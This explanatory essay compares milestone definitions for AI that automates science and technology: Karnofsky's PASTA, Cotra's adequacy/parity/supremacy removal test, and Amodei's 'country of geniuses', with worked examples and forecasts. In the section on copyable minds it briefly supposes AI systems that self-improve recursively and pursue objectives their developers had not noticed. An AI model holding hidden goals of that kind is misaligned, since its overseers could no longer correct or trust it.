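# Automated Science and Technology as a Milestone for Advanced AI

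## What research involves and why a milestone might be built on it

Automated science and technology means research and invention that AI systems carry out without people. Some forecasters and AI companies treat it as the decisive point in the development of AI. Most discussions use a different milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. The two may not be reached together, because an AI system might make discoveries in chemistry and still fail at jobs most adults can do, or do ordinary office work well and never discover anything.

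### What a milestone definition is for

A milestone definition describes an event precisely enough that people who disagree about AI can later agree on whether it has happened. Forecasters need one because a prediction can't be shown wrong unless people agree on what would count as the event happening. Governments and companies need one when a rule or contract takes effect at a certain level of AI ability.

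OpenAI and Microsoft tried to base a commercial agreement on such a definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The next year OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, on the understanding that Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traces what happened next. Press reports in December 2024 revealed that a later agreement tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion, which measure commercial success more than intelligence. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that the two companies' revenue-sharing deal would last until the panel verified one. Six months later Microsoft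 (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

Forecasts of full automation can depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ, but it may matter that the people who answered about occupations had first thought through particular ones,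 such as truck driver and surgeon.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction sites such as Metaculus have to pick concrete criteria, which are narrower than what most people mean by AGI. Narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the sites' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys. Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that often share one name: an ability first exists in some company's laboratory, products with that ability come into wide use, and the economy or national security visibly changes. These events could be decades apart or very close together. In war games in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

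### Matching people, or advancing knowledge

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use. Four compare AI with people across a wide range of work. Two concern research, one covering AI that automates AI development and the other AI that does original science at an expert level.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of AI with people. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and it borrows its tests from the psychology of human intelligence. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

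This definition of AGI is among the most checkable, but it measures something quite far from research. It gives auditory skill, which includes keeping a musical beat, the same weight as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. That is reasonable for measuring human breadth, but a chemist doesn't need to keep a beat. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so a system could score 100% without knowing how to run a research project.

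The alternative is to ask only whether AI can advance knowledge and technology unaided. The grant-maker and forecaster Holden Karnofsky proposed such a milestone in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* in 2021. He called it PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He chose it over AGI because he thought the debate over AGI carried unnecessary baggage. He argued that something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history, because the shortage of human minds limits innovation. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has a related idea, "powerful AI", which would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields.

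A research milestone is therefore more closely tied to the consequences that people worry or hope about. It is also harder to test, because there is no standard exam for advancing knowledge and "unaided" is hard to define when applied to how discoveries are made.

### One discovery, step by step

Most research projects pass through six steps: choosing a problem, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, interpreting the result and persuading other people to accept or use it. Researchers often return to earlier steps, but the list is good enough for following a real case. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for a new battery material in which AI had a large part. The team came from Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government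 laboratory.

**Choosing the problem.** Ordinary lithium-ion batteries contain a liquid electrolyte, the medium that ions cross as the battery charges and drains. The liquid lets ions move quickly, but it is flammable, and its reactions with the electrodes wear the battery out, according to Live Science's *Scientists used AI to build a low-lithium battery from a new material*. A solid electrolyte might avoid the fire risk, and one with less lithium might be cheaper. Two of the Microsoft scientists, not a program, conceived the project.

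**Forming hypotheses.** The team took known crystal structures from a database and swapped in other elements from a list of 54, which produced 32,598,079 candidates. Each candidate is a small hypothesis that the compound will be stable and let lithium through. Using machine-learning models fitted to the results of earlier physics calculations, the team discarded the candidates that looked unstable, leaving 589,609. More filters removed compounds that would conduct electrons or break down at battery voltages. The team checked the remaining candidates with slower physics simulations, then dropped materials that were too expensive, stiff or dense. That left 23, of which 18 had compositions nobody had reported before. The screening took less than 80 hours on about a thousand rented virtual computers.

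The filters relied on human judgment. The team set the voltage filter so strictly that most known electrolytes would have failed it, and they expect a looser setting would have turned up more candidates.

The team chose to test four compounds of lithium, yttrium and chlorine, one of which also contained sodium. They chose partly for convenience, since the material they pursued was related to ones they already knew how to make, as Science News Explores' *Artificial intelligence helped design a new type of battery* reported. X-rays would show whether each crystal had the predicted structure, and electrical measurements how easily ions moved through it.

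Scientists at the government laboratory ran the experiment by hand. They weighed out powders in a sealed box of argon gas, ground them with a mortar and pestle, pressed them into pellets, sealed the pellets in quartz and heated them for five hours at 450 to 550 °C. Humidity damaged some samples on the way to the X-ray machine. The predictions fared worse than one might expect from the screening numbers. Attempts to make the three lithium-only compounds all produced the same material, in a form chemists already knew. Only the sodium-lithium compound had the structure the computer had predicted.

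At 100 °C, the new compound had a conductivity of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ siemens per centimetre, compared with 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ for its sodium-only parent. Chen and colleagues describe the gain as more than two orders of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of about 37. The simulations had predicted 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at room temperature, about fifty times the value measured at 100 °C, even though heat should increase conductivity. The more interesting finding was that sodium and lithium ions seemed to work together in one solid electrolyte, which researchers had assumed they would not do. In eeNews Europe's *Solid state battery electrolyte enables sodium and lithium battery*, Vijay Murugesan, a leader of the laboratory work, said the two seemed to help each other. Chen and colleagues offer possible reasons, such as wider channels in the crystal, and leave the question to further work.

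**Persuading others.** The team wrote a paper, filed two provisional patents and built a working prototype battery. They also had to persuade people before the experiments began, since Microsoft paid for the laboratory work and part of it depended on being awarded access to a federal research facility. Outsiders judged the result for themselves, and Utility Dive reported that the speed of the search was more significant than the material, which was still under study.

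Chemistry World reported that finding and making the material took just under nine months. Eighty hours is a little over 1% of that time. In *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Microsoft called identifying candidates "only the first step".

Generating candidates, screening them, analysing data and drafting the paper all happen in software, where AI can work at its own speed. Making and measuring the material requires a laboratory. Robots can do some of this work, and Chen and colleagues mention early successes by automated laboratories in making new materials, but the furnace step still takes five hours. Money, permission and acceptance come from other people. The mix varies greatly by field. A mathematician needs almost no equipment, while a drug trial needs hundreds of patients and a regulator's approval. Anyone who defines a milestone as AI doing research "unaided"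 therefore has to decide whether a system qualifies if it plans every experiment but human technicians carry them out.

### Science, technology and AI R&D

People often confuse science with technology when they discuss what AI might automate. Science produces knowledge, such as the fact that sodium and lithium ions can both move through a particular crystal. Technology produces things that work at a price someone will pay, such as a car battery that charges fast and lasts for years. Chen and colleagues filtered compounds partly by cost, softness and weight, which had nothing to do with whether a compound would conduct ions but affected whether a manufacturer could use it. They think that finding a technologically useful material is probably orders of magnitude harder than finding one that a laboratory can make. An AI system could therefore be excellent at science and still leave most of the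 work of developing useful technology undone.

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into much the same steps as other research: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work more finely. Named after a US database that breaks occupations into tasks, it lists more than sixty tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The list describes how people do the work now, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI systems might make progress in entirely different ways.

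AI R&D differs from battery research in two ways that matter for a milestone. Its experiments run on computers and require no lab work, though they do need a great deal of computing power. It also produces better AI, which can then do more AI R&D. An AI company could therefore automate its own research while chemists still worked at the bench much as before. Whether the rest of science would soon follow is a separate question. PASTA covers all three kinds of work, whereas the "automated AI researcher" that several companies are trying to build covers only AI R&D.

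### Language models, agents and training by reward

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command, until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

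Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Karnofsky gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that began by making random chess moves against itself and improved using only the rules and who won each game.

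Some steps of research are easy to score. A computer can check within minutes whether code runs, or whether each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. The choice of a research problem takes much longer to score because its value may stay unclear for years. Karnofsky imagined human judges rating an AI at a game of "cause scientific and technological advancement" and called the idea wildly impractical. He thought developers would more likely train separate AIs for separate research jobs, some of which would judge whether a paper was original or contained errors.

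By December 2026 AI agents could do much of the software side of research. They often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had helped to settle famous open problems in mathematics, a feat that the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey had expected to take 27 years. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had by September reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

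## AI that automates all the human work in science and technology

OpenAI's September 2026 agents worked on tasks that people had chosen. AI reaches Karnofsky's milestone when people no longer need to choose the tasks or do much else in research. His 2021 definition of PASTA requires AI to "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. Whether a system qualifies depends on how one reads almost every phrase of that definition.

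### The definition, phrase by phrase

A loose reading of "essentially" would include AI that does 99% of the work. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, conceded that 99% might be far too little. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get clearance from a regulator. The missing 1% would then be a bottleneck, limiting the overall pace however fast the other steps become.

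Suppose a project has a hundred tasks and takes a hundred days, and the one task that AI can't do takes ten of those days. If AI finished the other ninety-nine tasks instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it could go at most ten times faster. If the remaining task took fifty days, the project could go at most twice as fast. The maximum speedup therefore depends on how long the remaining tasks take, rather than on the share of tasks that AI can do.

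So Karnofsky reads "essentially" strictly. People could keep only a small set of tasks. He said he was forecasting "something pretty extreme" when he forecast this kind of AI, and he admitted he had not spelled out how AI could do each research activity quickly.

In the battery project, "all of the human activities" would include weighing powders, filing patents and persuading managers to pay, as well as thinking. The definition covers only what people do, so the furnace would still take five hours. Karnofsky accepts that progress might have to wait for real-world experiments even if AI did every human job. In a field where experiments take years, AI could fully meet the definition and the field might still move slowly.

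The activities are also limited to science and technology. Karnofsky thought it might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers in space. Each would help make more of the others, so energy, materials and computing power could all grow explosively while human nurses and schoolteachers kept working as before.

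The phrase "needed to speed up" narrows the list further, because it excludes tasks that AI could skip and still advance a field. Scientists spend a lot of time on grant applications and committee meetings, for example, and AI might not need to do either. Karnofsky did not give a number for the speedup.

Finally, Karnofsky meant PASTA to cover either a single system or a collection of them. He expected companies to develop different AIs for different jobs, each with its own source of revenue, until some set of them could do everything in research that had once required a person. In that case PASTA would have no launch date, and two people could agree about what every existing system can do but disagree about whether the systems together amount to PASTA.

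### Transformative AI, and why not AGI

PASTA is a specific form of transformative AI, which Karnofsky describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. The broader term classifies AI by its effects, while PASTA refers to what the AI can do. AI might transform the world through warfare or surveillance without doing any research. PASTA might also exist for a while in one company's laboratory without changing the world outside it.

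Karnofsky argues that PASTA would be transformative once people used it. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he put the chance of something "PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He was therefore forecasting the consequences as much as the ability, which makes the forecast harder to check.

In the same essay, Karnofsky doubted that AI would advance as a student does, from passing a fourth-grade science exam to earning a doctorate, or that it would take over truck driving first and science last. Computers were superhuman at chess long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. A forecaster who waits for AGI by watching for AI to match people at ordinary jobs might get no warning of AI that can do science, so it makes sense to define the milestone by the ability to do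 research.

An earlier survey of AI researchers covered machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Karnofsky counted such machines as PASTA because "every task" presumably includes research. PASTA, however, need not be able to do every task, such as driving a truck. In one route Karnofsky imagined, AIs would first pick up general abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming, and then learn science much as a student does. AI built that way would probably be good at many other things too.

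### Scarce minds and copyable ones

Karnofsky cares about this ability because he thinks a shortage of human minds limits innovation. New ideas come from people, and the number of people grows slowly. Computers help, but the supply of people still limits the pace as long as some necessary part of the work requires a person.

AI that could do every part would remove that limit, because it is software. It takes more than twenty years to train one human scientist, whereas PASTA systems, as Karnofsky pictures them, could make copies of themselves, including temporary ones, and run them at different speeds. Some of the copies' ideas would be about making AI better or cheaper to run. The same budget would then support more copies, which would have more ideas, and so on. The speed of this loop depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

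Karnofsky thought PASTA systems could cause an explosion in science and technology without being cleverer than people, if they were as good as people at making more PASTA systems. They might also edit themselves to become better at research, which might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors. He thought the explosion could be dangerous, since the systems might have objectives of their own that their developers had not noticed.

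Minds do seem to be a scarce input, but the argument is weaker on what becomes scarce next. Copies need chips and electricity, and their experiments need equipment and time. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, now provides some evidence on this for AI R&D. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) used the assessment to examine each link in the loop: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed, but he changed his view of the link from labour to total effort only a little. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without computing power becoming a bottleneck, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage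 of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

### How much faster?

A reader of Karnofsky's series objected that the definition of PASTA doesn't specify the size of the speedup, which could be marginal or many orders of magnitude, and that Karnofsky sometimes seemed to assume the larger kind. The reader added that full automation need not bring an explosion. Machines already do most of the calculating, simulating and illustrating in science, so researchers from an earlier century might think nearly all of it had been automated. Science might go from 90% automated to 99% over many years while growth looks quite ordinary.

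In reply, Karnofsky said he believed that some degree of automation would bring far faster progress than anyone had ever seen, but he did not think this was self-evident or that his essays had rigorously proved it. His reply leaves room for dispute between two forecasters who want to bet on PASTA. If research became 20% faster after AI took over most of it, they could disagree about whether PASTA had arrived.

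One answer to the point about earlier centuries is that science would still have stopped if the scientists had gone home, no matter how much of the calculating was done by machines. A measure of automation should distinguish machines that do 90% of the work but need people to keep going from machines that can carry on alone.

### Removing the people

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, proposed measuring a field's automation by how far its output would fall if all the people were removed. In every major part of the economy, output would always have fallen by 100%. Farmers have ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve, as they would have a thousand years ago.

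She names three thresholds:

- Adequacy is the point at which AIs alone can make some progress, however slow, so that removing the people costs less than 100%.
- Parity is the point at which losing the AIs would slow a field more than losing the people would. People may still be better at many important parts of the work.
- Supremacy is the point at which output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached it, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program and costs money.

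Cotra also defines a threshold for "full automation" of AI R&D, between parity and supremacy. AI R&D is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) uses a stricter figure of about 5%.

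Suppose a field makes 10 units of progress a year with people and AIs together, 6 with AIs alone and 3 with people alone. Removing the people would slow progress by 40%, and removing the AIs would slow it by 70%. The field has passed parity because removing the AIs would slow it more. It has not reached full automation because the 40% slowdown from removing the people is well above the 25% threshold.

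Now let the 6 vary and keep the other two numbers fixed, so that removing the AIs always costs 70%.

| Progress with AIs alone | Effect of removing the people | Furthest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% loss | None |
| 2 | 80% loss | Adequacy |
| 6 | 40% loss | Parity |
| 8 | 20% loss | Full automation, with Cotra's 25% limit |
| 9.6 | 4% loss | Full automation, with Redwood Research's 5% limit |
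| 11 | 10% gain | Supremacy |

A field reaches parity when the AIs alone make more than 3 units, which is what the people alone can make. Full automation requires the AIs alone to make more than 7.5 units. People can therefore still contribute a great deal long after a field reaches parity.

In the original example the two losses, 40% and 70%, add up to 110%. They would add up to exactly 100% only if people and AIs worked side by side without affecting each other, so that their joint output equalled the sum of what each could make alone. Here one group alone would make 6 units and the other 3, and the tenth unit exists only because they work together. In farming, an extreme case, removing the people would eliminate the whole harvest, and Cotra guesses that removing the machines would eliminate well over 90% of it. The sum can also be below 100%. If AIs alone made 8 units and people alone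 made 7, the losses would be 20% and 30%, because each could do most of what the other does.

This partly answers the objection about speed. Removing the people from a field shows how far AI has automated it, which Cotra's thresholds quantify, while removing the AIs shows how much they speed it up. In the example, the AIs raise progress from 3 units to 10, a speedup of about 3.3 times.

A field can be almost fully automated without becoming much faster. Suppose people alone would produce 9 units of output, AIs alone 9.5, and both together 10. Removing the people would reduce output by only 5%, well within Cotra's limit for full automation, and the field would also be past parity. But the AIs would have sped it up by only about 11%. The reader who commented on Karnofsky's series was right that automation does not guarantee an explosion. With Cotra's test, forecasters can at least give separate,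 testable numbers for the degree of automation and the size of the speedup.

### Why nobody can run the test

No AI company is going to dismiss its researchers to test whether AI can do their work alone. Adequacy is especially easy to miss because when AIs first become barely able to do research alone, people will still be far better at it, so nobody will have a reason to hand the work over. In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI agents left to run AI R&D would probably get hopelessly stuck, and that progress would stop within weeks. But she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy.

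A short trial without human staff wouldn't show whether AI had automated all their work. If the staff of an AI company took a week off, the agents could spend it finishing experiments that people had already designed. The effect of the staff's absence would show up only when the agents had to decide what to do next. Anyone running a proper test would have to specify how long the staff stay away and whether the agents get time to adapt.

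The effect of removing the AIs is a little easier to estimate, because there was a time before they were much use. Redwood Research says a field has reached parity when it would be better off firing everyone than going back to the AI of 2020. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's headline estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, even though METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

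There is no comparable record for the other half of the test, since AIs have never run AI R&D without people. Measured speedups don't show that they could, because a company could double its pace with AI and still be unable to continue without its staff. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

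### AI research and AI production

Cotra applies her three thresholds to two areas, AI research and AI production, giving six milestones. AI production covers everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, the factories that make them, the equipment in those factories and the power plants. She chose these two areas because she expects them to determine how fast every other field advances.

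She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years of April 2026, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within a year after that. She expected the last step to be short because parity would in effect give the world millions of AI researchers instead of thousands. Redwood Research reports her median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Redwood's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although its version of production also covers the ability to win wars. These forecasts all predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led Davidson to expect full automation of AI R&D sooner than he had before.

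Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the forecast. The choice of field may matter more than the exact percentage. Redwood Research put the chance of parity in AI R&D by the end of 2028 at 30%, and the chance of full automation under its strict 5% standard only slightly lower, at about 26%. But its dates for research and production are more than three years apart, because production involves mines, construction sites and factories.

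PASTA is wider than AI research, and it differs from AI production, which includes much routine factory work that is not research. Still, Cotra's list of what goes into AI production looks a lot like the short list of technologies that Karnofsky thought might be enough, which includes computers, energy sources and robots. Both are looking for the smallest set of activities that could keep growing without people.

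### AI that cannot do the laboratory work

An AI might choose problems, form hypotheses, design experiments, analyse the data and write the papers, but still need human technicians to grind powders and load the furnace. Under a strict reading of the definition, this AI is not PASTA, at least in chemistry, because the research cannot go on without the technicians' work. The same AI could qualify in mathematics, and it would come close in AI R&D, where the experiments run on computers.

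In chemistry, the result of the removal test depends on who leaves. If everyone leaves, no one makes samples and experimental progress stops, so the field hasn't even reached adequacy. If only the scientists leave and the technicians stay, progress might barely slow. Cotra's rule for AI companies removes the technical staff but presumably leaves the electricians who keep the data centres running. Extending the rule to a laboratory science requires deciding whether technicians count as technical staff.

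Karnofsky's reasoning about scarcity offers a way to decide. Skilled scientists are rare, but people who can do manual work are not, especially if AI can tell them what to do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed such an arrangement, in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and AI directs every movement. Cotra suggested that a thousand such workers might be enough for a whole AI economy. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because robots could do 99% of many jobs but someone would have to be on site for the last 1%, for instance at a mine in Chile. A laboratory is an easier case, since all its work happens in one building.

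But human technicians cannot be copied the way software can. If the AI designed a hundred times as many experiments, the laboratory would need about a hundred times as many technicians, or good robots. Research could speed up a lot and then grow only as fast as the laboratory could hire. That falls short of the feedback loop that made PASTA interesting, so it seems better to count this AI as a near miss.

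The technicians may also know things that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because the missing workers knew which settings prevent which faults on which machine. Cotra replies that either companies will have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or AI will be capable enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her second answer is fairly convincing for a chemistry laboratory, where a spoiled sample wastes a day or two, but less so for a chip factory.

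### Many narrow tools and a few human managers

In the other hard case, AI systems can do nearly every task on a list of research tasks, but people still coordinate the work. Suppose a field has a hundred AI systems, each excellent at one task. One predicts crystal structures, another designs syntheses, and another runs the robots. People decide which system to use next, pass results between systems, and notice when something has gone wrong.

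Karnofsky allows for a collection of systems, but this one doesn't qualify because the collection must also do the coordinating. He imagined "manager" AIs that would oversee the specialised ones and allocate their work. The removal test gives the same result. Without the people, the hundred systems would stop and progress would fall by 100%. The field would fall short of adequacy even if removing the AIs would cut its progress by 95%.

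Real systems are already somewhere between this case and full automation. In early 2026 Redwood Research tested a program that organised teams of AI agents on software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work. They often set poor priorities and tended to stop before trying the more serious improvements. On a hard AI R&D task they made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress, held back mostly by weak ideas and poor judgment about which ones to pursue. Redwood Research expected large gains if a person gave the agents 15 minutes of tips a day.

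Fifteen minutes is about 1% of a day, so by hours worked such a project would be 99% automated. Whether it could count towards PASTA depends on how much progress would be lost without those 15 minutes, and on how many projects there are. One person working an eight-hour day could advise 32 of them. A million projects would need about 31,000 people with good research judgment, and the supply of such people would again limit how fast research could grow.

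## Powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a datacenter

The chemistry AI that needs human technicians falls just short of PASTA, but it could count as "powerful AI", Dario Amodei's term for the level of AI that he thinks would transform the world. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sums up this AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks, so he now uses it to discuss both his hopes for medicine and his fears for national security.

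### The conditions, and how to check them

Under Amodei's definition, the AI must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. A computer can verify a proof and engineers can run the software, though critics would argue about the novel. The general condition is harder to check, because Nobel winners have taken no test of "pure intelligence" that an AI could take too, and the prize rewards particular discoveries rather than general intelligence.

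The AI must also have all the tools of a person working remotely, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, which is easy to check. Amodei's harder requirement is that it use all of these better than the most capable people in the world. This may be a higher bar than the Nobel condition, because it covers ordering materials and directing staff as well as thinking, and he doesn't limit it with a word like "most".

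The next property Amodei lists is autonomy, meaning that the AI can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Anyone could test this by giving the AI a long task and waiting, but it isn't clear whether Amodei is counting the time the AI takes or the time a person would need. An AI that works alone for a week does about ten weeks of human work if it runs at ten times human speed, and nearly two years' worth at a hundred times.

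Speed and the number of copies are the easiest conditions for an AI company to check. The computers that trained the model must be able to run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the company can calculate how many copies its chips will support. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei imagined 50 million geniuses who take ten mental actions for every one of ours, which would match the thinking of 500 million people.

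Finally, the copies must be able to work separately or together, as human colleagues do. This is harder to check than the number of copies. A million copies of one model might share the same blind spots, whereas people in a large company think differently from one another. If research requires that variety, AI could be able to do any single job in a company without being able to replace the whole staff.

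### What intelligence can't speed up

Amodei prefers to ask how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He gives the analogy of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He rejects both the idea that a country of geniuses in a datacenter would transform the world within days and the opposite view, that extra intelligence would add very little because data and institutions limit progress.

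He lists five things that could run short in the same way:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever scientist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than people can now.
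- People impose limits, through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws limit how fast anything can travel and how many transistors fit on a chip.

Most of these limits loosen over time. AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help build a bigger accelerator. Amodei therefore expects severe bottlenecks at first, and expects AI to gradually find ways around them, except for those set by physical law.

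### A century of biology in ten years

Despite those limits, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". It would include the end of most cancer and perhaps a human lifespan of about 150 years.

His argument depends on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that these discoveries would come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented, creative researchers.

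He has several reasons for thinking so. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Successful projects often began as small efforts that few people believed in, so large budgets don't explain their success. And many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so different teams could work on them at the same time.

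Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is also at least a hundredfold speedup. The two views are compatible because some work has a minimum duration. If a series of experiments takes three years however clever the scientists are, nobody can finish it in one, but a huge number of such series could run side by side over ten years.

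Amodei argues that clinical trials, which look like the obvious obstacle, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a very large trial. As a rule of thumb, halving the benefit quadruples the number of patients needed. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. If a good drug took about a year and needed a few attempts, many drugs could still get through trials within the decade.

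The clinical part of this argument is stronger than the tenfold guess. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may be more skilled, but they may also have good laboratories and reputations that attract money and students. CRISPR looks overdue only in hindsight, because in the 1980s nobody could tell which of many bacterial oddities would matter. A million AI scientists could investigate all of them, which supports Amodei's case, but each investigation would need laboratory work. Ageing is hard to study because a treatment's effect on lifespan takes decades to appear. Amodei says researchers would need reliable biological markers of ageing to get answers sooner.

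The number of copies and their ability to run whole projects matter most here. Amodei stresses that he means a "virtual biologist" who does everything biologists do, not a better tool for analysing data. Speed adds little while a copy waits for cells to grow. Genius may also matter less than the phrase "country of geniuses" suggests, since Amodei's guess of a tenfold speedup is based on a much larger supply of talented people.

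### Three claims that could prove the forecast wrong

In a blog post in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Its formal advice to the White House, which the post described, was more cautious and said only that powerful AI "could" arrive as soon as that. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who also ran the software tests at Redwood Research, tried to turn the forecast into something people could check. His essay, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, replaces Amodei's description with three claims about work that AI could take over:

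- AI can do all or virtually all AI R&D without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most relevant fields, AI can do virtually all the remote research work of almost any one company or laboratory, once it has enough background.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States.

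Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of the three. This test is generous, because one success would be enough to avoid a clear failure. He thinks the claim about AI R&D would be the easiest to settle, at least for employees of AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait if a company did not release its best model.

The claims are about what work people could hand over to AIs, and none of them mentions Nobel Prizes or intelligence. This makes them much easier to check by observation, but it also makes the milestone slightly different. A very large workforce of competent but unexceptional AIs might make the third claim true, and few people would call it a country of geniuses.

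Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was the trend in time horizons, the length of task that AI completes half the time. If the trend continued, AI would complete 16-hour software tasks half the time by the end of 2026, but he expected it to do worse on the messier work inside AI companies. Fully automating engineering would also require AI to beat the best engineers at the hardest tasks, not just match good ones at typical tasks. He thought powerful AI might then take one to four more years.

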